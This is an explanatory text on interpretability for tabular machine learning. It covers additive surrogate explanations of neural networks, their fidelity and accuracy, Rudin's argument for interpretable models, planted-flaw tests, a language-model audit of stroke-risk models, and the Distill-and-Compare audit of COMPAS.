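Nobody knows the correct curves for real data, so an analyst can only check how closely the sum of the fitted curves reproduces the network's predictions and how well it predicts the true labels. Tan and colleagues checked both on five data sets. Bikeshare is the record of bicycle rentals from the first section. Loan contains risk scores from an online lender. Magic comes from a telescope, and the task is to tell gamma rays from background particles. Pneumonia covers hospital patients, and the task is to predict their risk of death. FICO contains applications for credit secured on a home, from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO.

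The large and small networks have the same designs as before. Tan and colleagues trained them on 70% of each data set, chose their settings on 15%, tested them on the remaining 15%, and repeated this for five splits.

| | Bikeshare | Loan | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 17,000 | 42,506 | 19,000 | 14,199 | 9,861 |
| Features | 12 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 24 |
| Measure | RMSE | RMSE | AUC × 100 | AUC × 100 | AUC × 100 |
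| Large network | 0.38 | 1.91 | 94.06 | 82.18 | 79.37 |
| Small network | 0.60 | 2.71 | 92.52 | 81.81 | 79.08 |

The Bikeshare errors appear to be in hundreds of bicycles. The large network's error of 0.38 would then be 38 bicycles, close to the error of 36 for Chang and colleagues' best unrestricted model on the same data.

The next table covers eight explanations of the large network. Each cell gives accuracy against the true labels, followed in brackets by fidelity, the RMSE against the network's own output. That output is in log-odds for Magic, Pneumonia and FICO. Tan and colleagues reported fidelity for five of the eight methods in the 2018 version of the paper.

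| Explanation | Bikeshare | Loan | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 0.98 (0.92) | 2.35 (1.74) | 90.75 (1.78) | 82.24 (0.35) | 79.42 (0.15) |
| SAS | 0.98 (0.92) | 2.34 (1.71) | 90.58 (1.75) | 82.12 (0.35) | 79.51 (0.14) |
| Partial dependence | 1.00 (0.94) | 4.31 (3.85) | 82.78 (3.17) | 82.15 (0.47) | 79.47 (0.16) |
| gSHAP | 1.02 (0.96) | 5.10 (4.83) | 88.98 (2.15) | 82.31 (0.46) | 79.36 (0.16) |
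| gGRAD | 1.25 (1.20) | 6.04 (5.93) | 80.95 (2.93) | 81.88 (0.43) | 79.28 (0.16) |
| Sparse linear | 1.39 | 3.45 | 86.91 | 82.06 | 79.16 |
| Decision tree | 0.60 | 2.66 | 91.44 | 79.38 | 78.19 |
| SAT with pairs | 0.60 | 2.13 | 90.75 | 82.23 | 79.44 |

SAT's error on Bikeshare is more than two and a half times the network's, but SAT ranks cases as well as the network does on Pneumonia and FICO.

### What the gap measures

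For the two data sets scored by RMSE, we can work out what the student loses. Write $y$ for the true label, $F$ for the network and $G$ for the student. Since $y-G$ is the sum of $y-F$ and $F-G$,

$$E[(y-G)^2]=E[(y-F)^2]+E[(F-G)^2]+2E[(y-F)(F-G)].$$

The first term on the right is the network's squared error and the second is the squared fidelity score. The third depends on whether the part of the network that the student leaves out was correct. If it was, the third term is zero, and leaving that part out adds the full second term to the error.

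On Bikeshare the first two terms, 0.14 and 0.85, add up to 0.99, close to SAT's actual squared error of 0.96. Almost everything SAT leaves out was therefore a real pattern, and a large part of it must be the interaction of hour and working day. On Loan the first two terms add up to 6.68, but SAT's squared error is only 5.52. The third term is negative, which means the network had exaggerated its interactions, and dropping them removed some error along with the real patterns.

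The small network on Bikeshare is the opposite case. Its SAT student has a fidelity of 0.64, better than the 0.92 for the large network, and an accuracy of 1.00. The first two terms add up to 0.77, well below the student's squared error of 1.00. The small network learned only part of the interactions, so its student had less to leave out, but the student also misses everything that its teacher missed. A good fidelity score can mean that the teacher was too weak to learn much beyond single curves.

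Adding pair terms to SAT closes about three quarters of the gap in squared error between SAT and the network on Bikeshare, and about half on Loan. The decision tree does equally well on Bikeshare, with an error of 0.60, but it must be very large, because a tree of depth six with 64 leaves had an error of 1.00. On Pneumonia and FICO, which have the fewest records and the most features, the tree is the least accurate of all eight explanations. On Magic, SAT has the same score and the same reported uncertainty (±0.06) with and without pair terms. This could be a copying error, since the tree gains from interactions there and the network is more than three points ahead.

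On Pneumonia, SAT is as accurate as the network, but their predictions differ by an RMSE of 0.35 in log-odds. If the network gives a patient a 10% risk of death, a difference of that size would put SAT's estimate at about 7% or 14%. AUC measures only how well a model ranks the patients overall, so errors on individual patients can cancel. The most accurate explanation on Pneumonia is gSHAP, with an AUC of 82.31, although it is less faithful to the network than SAT. On FICO the difference between SAT and the network is smaller, at 0.15 in log-odds, which would move a 50% risk to about 54%.

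### Why splines and trees score alike

SAT and SAS minimise the same error and can both draw nearly any curve, so with thousands of records they approach the same best sum of curves. On Bikeshare the interactions, which neither can represent, dominate the fidelity score so strongly that it is a poor test of the curves. If one student's curves had an additional error of 0.1, its score would rise only from 0.92 to

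$$\sqrt{0.92^2+0.1^2}\approx0.925.$$

The small remaining differences are consistent with how the two methods work. Trees are flexible, which may help on Magic, and splines are smooth, which may help on FICO, where many of the curves are almost straight. Straight lines are nearly enough for FICO, where the sparse linear model scores 79.16, but not for Bikeshare, where the effect of the hour rises and falls twice a day.

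The method of obtaining the curves matters far more than their building blocks. On Loan, the curves from partial dependence, gSHAP and gGRAD all predict worse than straight lines trained on the network's outputs. Correlated features are a likely reason. These curves are not fitted jointly, so two features that carry the same information can both be credited with its effect, and the sum of their curves then overshoots.

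gGRAD has an additional weakness. For the small network on Magic, its fidelity is 35.40, compared with 1.12 for SAT. About 99% of the gradients lie between −5.6 and 6, but three are above 1,000 and thirteen are below −1,000, and these few produce absurd predictions for some records. The AUC is still 84.52, since a prediction that is far too high costs no more in a ranking than one that is slightly too high.

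### Shapley values before and after averaging

Tan and colleagues also scored individual Shapley values without averaging them into curves. For each test record, they added up the values and compared the total with the true label. The RMSE was 0.37 on Bikeshare and 1.99 on Loan, versus 1.02 and 5.10 for the averaged curves.

The individual values do so well because they add up to the network's prediction by construction. Their error is therefore the network's own error, 0.38 on Bikeshare, apart from small inaccuracies in computing them. Any other division of the prediction among the features, even an arbitrary one, would score the same. Selbæk and Hammer warn of a similar problem with a predictor that interpolates between the Shapley totals of nearby records. It gives the same answers with invented values, as long as each record's total stays the same. The error of 0.37 is therefore a poor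 measure of how good the explanation is. The values also cannot predict a new case on their own, because computing them requires running the network on that case.

Averaging Shapley values produces curves that can predict a new case, but it removes any effect that depends on other features. In the four-cell bicycle example, the two Shapley values for 8 a.m., 110 and −30, both become 40. SAT also has to give working days and days off the same value for a given hour, so it scores hardly better on Bikeshare, at 0.98.

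Many tools go further and average the sizes of a feature's contributions over all records to get one importance score. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues point out in *Summarize with Caution* (2021) that such an average can hide behaviour that affects only one group, such as older patients. All ten developers they interviewed used these averages somewhere in their work.

### The case for using an interpretable model instead

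If a sum of curves predicts deaths from pneumonia as well as the network does, a hospital could use the curves instead. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should train a model that is interpretable from the start wherever a decision seriously affects people.

Part of Rudin's argument is that explanations "must be wrong," because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which ones to trust. A surrogate can also make the same predictions from different features, so Rudin would call it a summary of predictions instead of an explanation. Adding a surrogate also means there are two models to check when something goes wrong.

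Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models necessarily predict less well. On tables of meaningful features, the difference in accuracy between simple and complex methods is often insignificant once the data are well prepared. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Much larger gains came from understanding the results, finding errors in the data and reprocessing them, which is easier with an interpretable model.

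Rudin suggests two possible rules. The stricter would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

The claim that we can't know which explanations are wrong is too strong for additive students. An analyst who can query the black box can run both models on any record and see how much their outputs differ. But comparing outputs doesn't answer the objection that the two models may use different features. Replacing the black box also requires control over it. A regulator or journalist examining a company's risk score can't replace it but still needs to find out what it does.

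### Credit risk, where the simple model wins

The FICO data are a good test of the claim about accuracy, because several groups have fitted interpretable models to them directly. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) divides each feature into intervals and assigns points to each interval, so every curve is a step function. Where risk should in theory only rise or only fall with a feature, the fitting procedure enforces this. This additive model had an AUC of 0.805 in ten-fold cross-validation. A second version, which first combines related features into ten sub-scores, reached 0.806. The neural networks in the comparison scored between 0.750 and 0.800.

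Only part of that advantage comes from the additive form. The best network also used the intervals, and the same network with the original features scored only 0.750. Logistic regression with the intervals reached 0.801. Preparing the data well mattered more than choosing between a network and a sum of curves, which is close to what Rudin says about such data.

An even simpler model won one of the prizes in the FICO competition. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a set of two rules with three conditions each, which classified 72% of applicants correctly, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. In the lending paper, however, the same algorithm had an AUC of only 0.621. A yes-or-no rule set puts applicants into two groups and cannot rank them within a group. It may be enough for accepting or rejecting applications at a fixed threshold, but a lender who wants to set interest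 rates by risk would need the curves.

Bikeshare is harder to reconcile with Rudin's position, because no sum of single curves, however trained, comes near the network's accuracy. An interpretable alternative needs pair terms. If it is meant for forecasting and the true labels are available, training on them seems better than training on a network's outputs. The pair models that Chang and colleagues trained on the rental counts had errors of about 50 bicycles, while the SAT student with pairs had an error of about 60. This comparison is rough, because the splits and the selection of pairs differ.

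### High fidelity without the predictive gain

A student can reproduce most of the variance in a network's predictions and still lose the accuracy advantage that justified using the network. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, from the section on formulas, a linear student reproduced 92% of that variance. The network's whole advantage over a linear model trained on the data was 9 percentage points of $R^2$, so the missing 8% could include nearly all of it. A fidelity score is easier to judge when it is reported alongside the black box's advantage over a simple model.

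Eshbaugh's other real data set, on California house prices, shows that the same fidelity can come with very different accuracy. Eshbaugh trained a network and its linear student on only the middle 80% of the income range. The table gives their results for that range and for the two income groups excluded from training.

| Test districts | Fidelity ($R^2$) | Network's RMSE | Student's RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
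| Middle incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity is nearly the same for middle and high incomes, but the student predicts much worse than the network for middle incomes and better for high incomes. The network is extrapolating at high incomes, where a straight line is presumably a safer guess. Users therefore can't conclude from a high or stable fidelity score that the predictions are good. Eshbaugh tested only linear students, and a student with flexible curves would come closer to the network in all three groups.

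### Predictors built from explanations

The real-data part of Selbæk and Hammer's study, published in September 2026, is the most direct test of Rudin's argument. They applied the same four kinds of model as in their artificial tests to 13 data sets, eight for classification and five for regression, and split each at random 20 times. They again used the sum of an explanation's curves as the predictor. The explanations were partial dependence, ALE, averaged SHAP values and LIME, which fits a small linear model around each record.

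The theoretical basis is a proposition about partial dependence. If the features are independent, then among all sums of single-feature functions the one closest to the model $F$ in mean squared error is

$$G(x)=E[F(X)]+\sum_j\big(PD_j(x_j)-E[F(X)]\big).$$

The section on the two-input formula showed this for two features, and the proof for more features is much the same. The share of the model's variance that this sum reproduces,

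$$R^2_{\text{add}}=1-\frac{E[(F(X)-G(X))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(F(X))},$$

is then an upper limit for every additive explanation. A low score at that limit is the fault of the model's interactions and not of the explanation.

$R^2_{\text{add}}$ is no longer an upper limit when features are correlated, and 48% of the other three methods' scores on the real data exceeded it. The table shows average results. Its second column gives the $R^2$ after each curve is multiplied by its own best coefficient, and the AUC can only refer to the eight classification data sets.

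| Predictor | $R^2$ with the model | $R^2$ after rescaling | AUC for true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of four) | | | 0.917 |
| Spline model fitted to the labels | | | 0.900 |
| SHAP curves | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the labels | | | 0.883 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

As a check, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the heights within each curve. The $R^2$ for partial dependence fell from 0.702 to −0.654, far worse than always predicting the average, so the scores depend on the shapes of the curves.

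Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin's view, though they don't claim to settle the debate. The interpretable spline model has an AUC 0.017 lower than the black box's, while the SHAP curves convey almost as much about the task as the spline model does. One can therefore keep the more accurate black box and still show users nearly everything an additive model would show them.

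That conclusion is stronger than the results support. The SHAP curves leave about a fifth of the variance in the models' predictions unexplained. They come close to the spline model because both lack interactions, and the black box is probably more accurate largely because it includes them. A bank that used the black box and showed its customers the curves would leave those interactions out of its explanation. The comparison also omits interpretable models with pair terms, which could have narrowed the gap of 0.017.

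Selbæk and Hammer also say that correlation at levels typical of real tables lowers the $R^2$ of partial dependence by only 1% to 2%, an estimate from artificial data with a correlation of 0.3. On their real data, however, rescaling raises the $R^2$ from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%. In artificial data with a correlation of 0.85, partial dependence reproduced tree models with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, but neural networks with only 0.54. Rescaling raised the figure for networks to about 0.81. They suspect, but have not tested, that networks return inflated or deflated values for unrealistic combinations of features, while a tree can only return values it has learned from real records. This would fit the poor results for partial dependence on Loan and Magic, where the models were networks.

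Selbæk and Hammer excluded the Magic data, where the sum of the partial dependence curves for a support vector machine was so much worse than a constant prediction that it dominated every average. They acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. Tan and colleagues kept Magic, where partial dependence has an AUC of 82.78, eight points below SAT.

The study has other limits. It scores fidelity for classifiers on probabilities instead of log-odds, because some tree models predict probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite. It doesn't test whether using more or fewer than 20 intervals would change the SHAP curves. It also can't show whether anyone would understand the curves, since an explanation spread over forty features could still score well.

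### The cost of interpretability on current benchmarks

The best black-box models for tables have improved a great deal since 2018, which makes the claim of equal accuracy harder to defend in general. *TabArena* (2025) compares many methods by Elo, a rating from chess in which a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. Its additive entry is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves from bagged boosted trees, as SAT does, and usually includes some pair terms. After tuning, the EBM scored 1292, compared with 1569 for the best neural network, 1532 for the boosted-tree method LightGBM and 919 for linear models. At these ratings, the network would beat the EBM about five times for every loss, and the EBM would beat a linear model more than eight times.

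The leading methods have since moved further ahead. They are now tabular foundation models, networks trained in advance on many tables that can predict from a new table's labelled records without further training. In the 2025 results, the boosted-tree method CatBoost would have needed to reduce its error by 7.6% on average to match the best method. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published in September, that figure is 16.1%. *TabAbax* (2026), published in November, reports a 92% win rate for the foundation model TabPFN-3.5 among 99 methods. The networks that Tan and colleagues explained are therefore modest by present standards, and a student of a current model might lose more interactions.

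The ranking is different on some small tables. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a black-box foundation model only to choose which interactions to include. They then trained an EBM on the true labels, and it makes predictions without the foundation model. On one collection of regression tasks, where they compared six models by squared error, this EBM had an average rank of 2.37, behind the foundation model (1.63) but ahead of XGBoost (3.30), a black-box boosted-tree method.

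Benchmarks like these answer only part of Rudin's argument, because they compare methods on fixed tables and leave out the repeated cleaning and rebuilding of data from which Rudin reports the largest gains. They do show that an organisation should measure whether methods are equally accurate rather than assume it, and the weaker of Rudin's two rules would require that measurement.

In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (October 2026), Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum avoid part of the dilemma by using the student itself to make predictions. They first fit one linear model to a foundation model's predictions for the whole table. For each new case, they find the training records that the foundation model represents most similarly and fit a second linear model to the first model's errors on those records. The prediction is the sum of the two models'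 outputs. Over 386 evaluations, the student scored 1.1 percentage points lower than its teacher, and it outperformed CatBoost in 266 of them.

Its explanation of how a score adds up is necessarily faithful, because the coefficients that explain the score also produced it. But the coefficients don't explain how the foundation model determines which records count as similar. They also change from case to case, so no single curve shows a feature's effect across its whole range.

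## Planted changes and flaws that the curves should reveal

A good fidelity score on real data shows that the student's total is close to the teacher's output, but not that any particular curve is right. To test a curve, an analyst can change the data in a known way, retrain the teacher on the changed data, train a new student and compare its curves with the old ones. The two sets of curves should differ only where the analyst made the change.

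### Why the change should appear in one curve

Suppose we add $\delta(x_j)$, which depends on a single feature, to every label. A teacher that learns this change perfectly goes from $F$ to $F+\delta$. The best additive approximation to a sum of two functions is the sum of their best additive approximations, and $\delta$ is already a single curve, so the student goes from $G$ to $G+\delta$. Interactions in $F$ don't affect the difference between the two students because both leave out the same ones. If the change adds 1 for a share $q$ of the records, the centred curve rises by $1-q$ for those records and falls by $q$ for all others, and the constant rises by $q$.

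This reasoning holds only if the teacher uses the planted change, which it may not. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) points out that a model can fail to use a planted feature, such as a watermark, even when the feature matches the labels perfectly, because the original features may already predict the labels well enough. To address this, the paper reassigns labels so that the original features become less useful.

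A teacher can also learn only part of a change. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, simulated hospital records in which deaths of women farmers over 65 often went unrecorded. They lowered the recorded risk in this group by 3.0 in log-odds, but the network trained on these labels predicted a risk only 1.60 lower than a network trained on correct labels did, so an explanation of the first network should show a drop of 1.60.

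In the same study, teacher networks trained on data with a planted threshold in one laboratory value also learned interactions between that value and others, although the simulated data contained none. Three networks trained on different resamples of the same patients had these interactions in common. An unexpected change in another curve may therefore correctly describe the teacher.

### Two bumps in the bicycle data

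Tan and colleagues planted a change in the Bikeshare data by adding 1.0 to the label of every record with a humidity between 55 and 65. If the labels are in hundreds of bicycles, as the network's errors suggest, this is 100 extra rentals an hour, more than two and a half times the large network's RMSE. They retrained the large network and trained a new student, whose humidity curve had an abrupt bump in the right range. Humidity is a favourable choice because it overlaps little with other features; its largest correlation is 0.346, with wind speed. They present the result as a plot, without measuring the height of the bump or how far the other curves moved.

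In a separate test, Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals whenever the actual temperature was between 15 and 18. The temperature curve then had a bump, but so did the curve for "feeling temperature", which has a correlation of 0.988 with the actual temperature. Someone who saw only the second curve would think that feeling temperature had its own effect on demand.

Training in small steps makes this kind of sharing likely. Suppose one of two standardised features has a linear effect, the other has none, and their correlation is $r$. Gradient descent then learns the sum of their coefficients $(1+r)/(1-r)$ times as fast as the difference, which is about 166 times at a correlation of 0.988. It therefore first splits the effect equally between the features and only much later moves all of it to the correct one. The ratio of speeds should be smaller for a narrow bump, because the two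 temperature ranges don't contain exactly the same records. The experiment does not show whether the sharing arose in the network or in the student. Querying the network with one temperature changed and the other fixed would help to settle this.

The two tests also differ in that the temperature test doubles the rentals, while the humidity test adds a fixed amount. Doubling adds 400 rentals to an hour that had 400 but only 20 to an hour that had 20, so it creates an interaction between temperature and hour. If the same share $q$ of records is in the temperature range at every hour, the heights of the hour curve should grow by a factor of about $1+q$. Tan and colleagues expected the other curves to stay almost the same, but this is strictly right only for the humidity test. Adding a fixed amount in both tests would have isolated the effect of correlation better.

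### Recovering bins that the student never saw

Medical data often contain categories instead of measurements. An expert may, for example, replace body temperature with normal, mild fever, moderate fever and high fever. Tan and colleagues trained one network on pneumonia data binned this way and another on the original measurements. Each network's student received only the original measurements and that network's outputs.

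For respiration rate and blood oxygen, the first network's curves showed the intervals that the experts had used. This is correct, because that network gives the same output for every value within an interval if the other features stay the same. An auditor could use the same method to discover that a black box sorts its inputs into categories.

The second network is a necessary control because students built from trees produce steps even when the teacher is smooth. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) demonstrates this problem using labels generated from known additive models. The paper compares eight fitting algorithms by the average distance between their curves and the correct ones, and finds that an algorithm's inductive bias can dominate a curve regardless of how the data were generated. A step is therefore good evidence of bins only if the same algorithm produces no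 such step when explaining a teacher trained without bins.

### A credit feature that runs the wrong way

The correct answer can also come from outside the data. Credit regulation requires some predictions to move in only one direction as a feature increases, and the FICO competition encouraged participants to enforce this for 16 features. Tan and colleagues had not enforced it in their network, so they used the student's curves to check whether the network had learned it. Fifteen of the 16 curves ran in the expected direction. The exception was the curve for months since the applicant last opened a credit account, which rose when it should have fallen. Partial dependence, gSHAP and gGRAD showed the same pattern.

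Tan and colleagues then checked the network directly, using the same queries as for partial dependence but examining each sample separately. In 70% of the samples, the prediction increased with the feature. The student therefore revealed a real property of the network that nobody had planted.

The other 30% matter too, because a curve can rise on average while the prediction falls for many applicants. If a change in a feature raised the log-odds by 0.2 for 70% of applicants and lowered them by 0.4 for the rest, the average would still rise by 0.02. For the same reason, the 15 curves that passed do not prove that the network treats every applicant as required. A lender who must guarantee this should build the restriction into the model, as in the additive lending model from the previous section.

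The direct check can create applicants who cannot exist, much like the houses in the sea. The data include the number of accounts opened in the past 12 months, which must be zero for an applicant who last opened an account 24 months ago, but the queries leave this number unchanged. The 70% describes the network's function, and the share among possible applicants could be different.

### A blinded audit of clinical models

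In the bicycle and pneumonia tests, the researchers knew where to look. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) had used planted defects to test explanations systematically, with separate tests for faults in the training data, the model and the inputs at test time. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then examined what happens when the user doesn't know what the defect is. The three types of explanation they tested were ineffective, especially for defects that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also indicated that a model relied on a defect when it did not. None of the three draws curves, but one can also ask whether a sum of curves would reveal a defect the user doesn't know about.

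Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a blinded test with data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They used 25 clinical features from the first 11,749 patients to train four types of model: logistic regression with splines, an EBM, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They trained one model of each type to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months. These eight clean models had AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794.

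From each clean model, Liu and Yang made three flawed copies by adding a function to its log-odds. Unlike Tan and colleagues, they did not retrain anything, so the flaw was certain to be in the model at full strength. To reverse a risk factor, they replaced $F(x)$ with

$$F(x)-2\big(F(x)-F(x_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient with the factor at its reference value. If having the factor had raised the log-odds by 0.8, it now lowered them by 0.8.

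| Flaw | Example | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low in a subgroup | −1.0 for women who have lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | Effect of age reversed | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | +1.0 when systolic blood pressure is above 159 | 24 of 24 |

A change of −1.0 in log-odds turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. The subgroups contained between 6% and 13% of the patients.

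GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models in three independent runs. Its only tool ran code that could send invented patients to the audited model and receive predictions. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules in advance, and a program applied them. They also saved every tool call. In the runs with query access only, they found no attempt to look inside the audited model. A typical run took 16 minutes.

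The auditor found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. All three misses involved the smallest reversal, that of a factor with an average effect of only 0.29 in log-odds. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the auditor listed the planted flaw first.

This is strong evidence that queries are enough to find large flaws of these kinds. The auditor's instructions did not mention planted flaws, but they did name the three kinds of problem, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that the study cannot show what the auditor would find without that hint. Their own search script found all 24 flaws, but they wrote it for these three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors.

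### Many reported problems, few of them serious

The auditor reported 1,132 problems, averaging 10.0 per run on flawed models and 17.3 on clean ones. A program could check 1,089 of them against the audited models. Of these, 655 (60%) failed, mostly because the effect was below the required average of 0.25 in log-odds. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

They then sorted the failures by what the model did. In 412 cases, the reported effect was present but too small. Nearly all of these were steps in boosted trees or EBMs, whose curves are made of steps. Their median size was 0.15, enough to move a risk of 50% to about 54%. Another 79 reports were true for at least 5% of the patients. The remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, did not match anything the program could find in the model.

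The auditor made 1.5 reports per run for logistic regressions, 4.1 for neural networks, 19.0 for boosted trees and 22.5 for EBMs. The order of the list was also less reliable when there was no planted flaw. In 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, the auditor reported at least one problem. The first problem listed passed the check in 6 of these runs and was not present at all in 11. Someone who doesn't know whether a model has a serious flaw can't just trust the first item, but each report is specific enough to test with a few more queries.

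Liu and Yang also asked for unexpected relationships and tested them on patients who had entered the trial later. Of 601 relationships from the clean models, 11% held, compared with 6% for random pairs of features. When they kept only relationships that the training data also supported, the share rose to 33%, about the same as the 30% for a simple regression search. A curve that describes a model accurately includes the noise the model has learned, so an odd bend in the curve is not enough to establish a medical finding.

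### How faithful the surrogates were

In each run, the auditor also wrote a surrogate for the model, made of straight lines, hinges (lines that start at a chosen value) and products of two features. The surrogates had a median of 128 terms and a median of 25.5 products. Because of the products, they were not purely additive and were closer to a student with pair terms than to SAT or SAS.

Liu and Yang compared them with a standard least-squares fit with 42 terms, which they call an analyst's surrogate, although no human analyst took part. It used splines for the continuous features, straight lines for the others and two interactions chosen in advance. The table gives the average $R^2$ with the audited model's log-odds, and the average absolute error in log-odds in brackets.

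| Audited model | Language model's surrogate | 42-term fit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 (0.010) | 0.988 (0.077) |
| EBM | 0.990 (0.085) | 0.973 (0.155) |
| Boosted trees | 0.977 (0.141) | 0.948 (0.209) |
| Neural network | 0.941 (0.269) | 0.925 (0.302) |
| All | 0.976 (0.126) | 0.959 (0.186) |

The language model's surrogates were more faithful for every type of model, but they had three times as many terms. A 128-term fit by a standard program might have done as well, but Liu and Yang did not test one. They say that a clinician could not take in such a surrogate at a glance. Giving the auditor the weights of the two clean networks raised $R^2$ only slightly, from 0.947 with queries alone to 0.951.

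The logistic regressions show that an explanation can reproduce 97% of the variance in a model's log-odds and still misrepresent a flaw that changes some patients' risk from 50% to 27%. The 42-term fit has the same form as these models, so it can reproduce the clean ones almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of up to 1.000. Any loss on the flawed copies must therefore come from the flaws, and the lowest $R^2$ there is 0.968.

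### Flaws that single curves spread out or hide

The humidity test can't reveal this kind of failure, because the planted change was itself a curve that the student could draw. A flaw in a subgroup defined by two conditions is partly an interaction. Suppose each condition applies to 30% of patients, independently of the other, and the model's log-odds are 1.0 too low when both apply. The best additive student would show the following:

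| Conditions that apply | Share of patients | Planted change | Change in the student | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9% | −1.00 | −0.51 | −0.49 |
| Only one | 42% | 0 | −0.21 | +0.21 |
| Neither | 49% | 0 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The student shows about half of the error for affected patients and a small error for many unaffected patients. In the curves, each condition appears to carry 0.3 less risk than before. A reader without a clean copy for comparison would have little reason to be suspicious.

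The part of the network's output that the student fails to reproduce is more informative. In their study of simulated hospital records, Liu and Yang fitted an additive model to the biased network's log-odds and used a script to search the remainder for groups of patients with unusual values. In under a second, the script found women farmers over 70, close to the correct group of women farmers over 65. A regression tree fitted to the same remainder missed the group and picked out extreme values of a laboratory test instead. GPT-6 Astra also chose an additive model as its reference, without being told to, and found almost exactly the right group in all six runs in which it could do calculations. Examining an additive student's errors can therefore help to locate a flaw that its curves don't show.

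Some interactions do not change the curves. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted effects in public data sets and asked six language models to find them. One type of effect raises the outcome when exactly one of two features is above its median and lowers it otherwise. If the features are independent, this effect changes neither feature's curve, like the product $x_1x_2$ in the formula tests.

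With only a programming tool, the models correctly answered 41.9% of the questions about how features affect the outcome. This rose to 68.0% when they could also consult summary statistics and the curves and pair terms of an EBM, though the experiment does not separate the contribution of each. In one example with road traffic data, the planted pair was month and temperature. Without the EBM, GPT-5.6 Luna chose month and weather description, a pair with 336 possible combinations for only 1,000 records. With the EBM, it compared six graphs of pair terms and chose the correct pair.

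## Auditing COMPAS and three other risk scores

People who examine a commercial risk score often have only its past outputs, whereas the language model that audited the stroke models could test them on any number of invented patients. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Through a public records request to Broward County, Florida, ProPublica obtained the scores of several thousand defendants, some facts about them and records of their later offences, but it could not run COMPAS on new cases. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to audit a black box with data of this kind.

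### Two additive models and their difference

The method fits two additive models to the same records. One is a student that imitates the risk score by minimising squared error. The other, the outcome model, predicts what happened later, such as whether the defendant reoffended. Both models build their curves from ensembles of short trees, as SAT does, and can include pair terms. For each feature, the auditor subtracts one curve from the other:

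$$d_i(x_i)=h_i^{\text{score}}(x_i)-h_i^{\text{outcome}}(x_i).$$

Where $d_i$ is positive, the score attaches more risk to that value of the feature than the outcomes support.

We can subtract one model from the other because both are sums of curves, whereas there is no obvious way to subtract one random forest from another. Fitting both models with the same algorithm on the same records also helps some fitting errors cancel. If the trees put a step where there should be a slope, they will often do so in both curves, so subtracting the curves removes much of that error.

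The two models must also use the same units. The outcome model works in log-odds, while a risk score may run from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 500. If the log-odds of the outcome rise in a straight line with the score, a single slope converts one into the other. The relationship was roughly straight for COMPAS, but not for a score from the Chicago police, where the risk hardly changed below a score of 350 and then rose sharply. A student trained on the raw Chicago score would have learned that bend, which alone would have made its curves differ from the outcome model's. Tan and colleagues therefore first fit a rising curve that converts each score into the log-odds observed at that score, and train the student on the converted scores. Because this step, called calibration, corrects the scale to match the outcomes, the audit can no longer show that a score exaggerates the danger of everyone near the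 top.

To separate real differences from noise, Tan and colleagues repeat the fit many times. They set aside a test set in $K$ different ways and, for each, divide the remaining records into training and validation sets in $L$ different ways. They average the $L$ curves for each test split and use the spread of the $K$ averages as the variance. The 95% confidence interval for a difference is

$$d_i \pm 1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(h_i^{\text{score}})+\mathrm{Var}(h_i^{\text{outcome}})-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_i^{\text{score}},h_i^{\text{outcome}})}.$$

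The covariance accounts for noise that moves both curves in the same direction. Tan and colleagues describe the intervals as conservative, meaning that they are, if anything, too wide. But each interval applies to only one value of a feature. With exact 95% intervals, an auditor who checks 50 ages should expect two or three apparent differences even if the true curves are identical.

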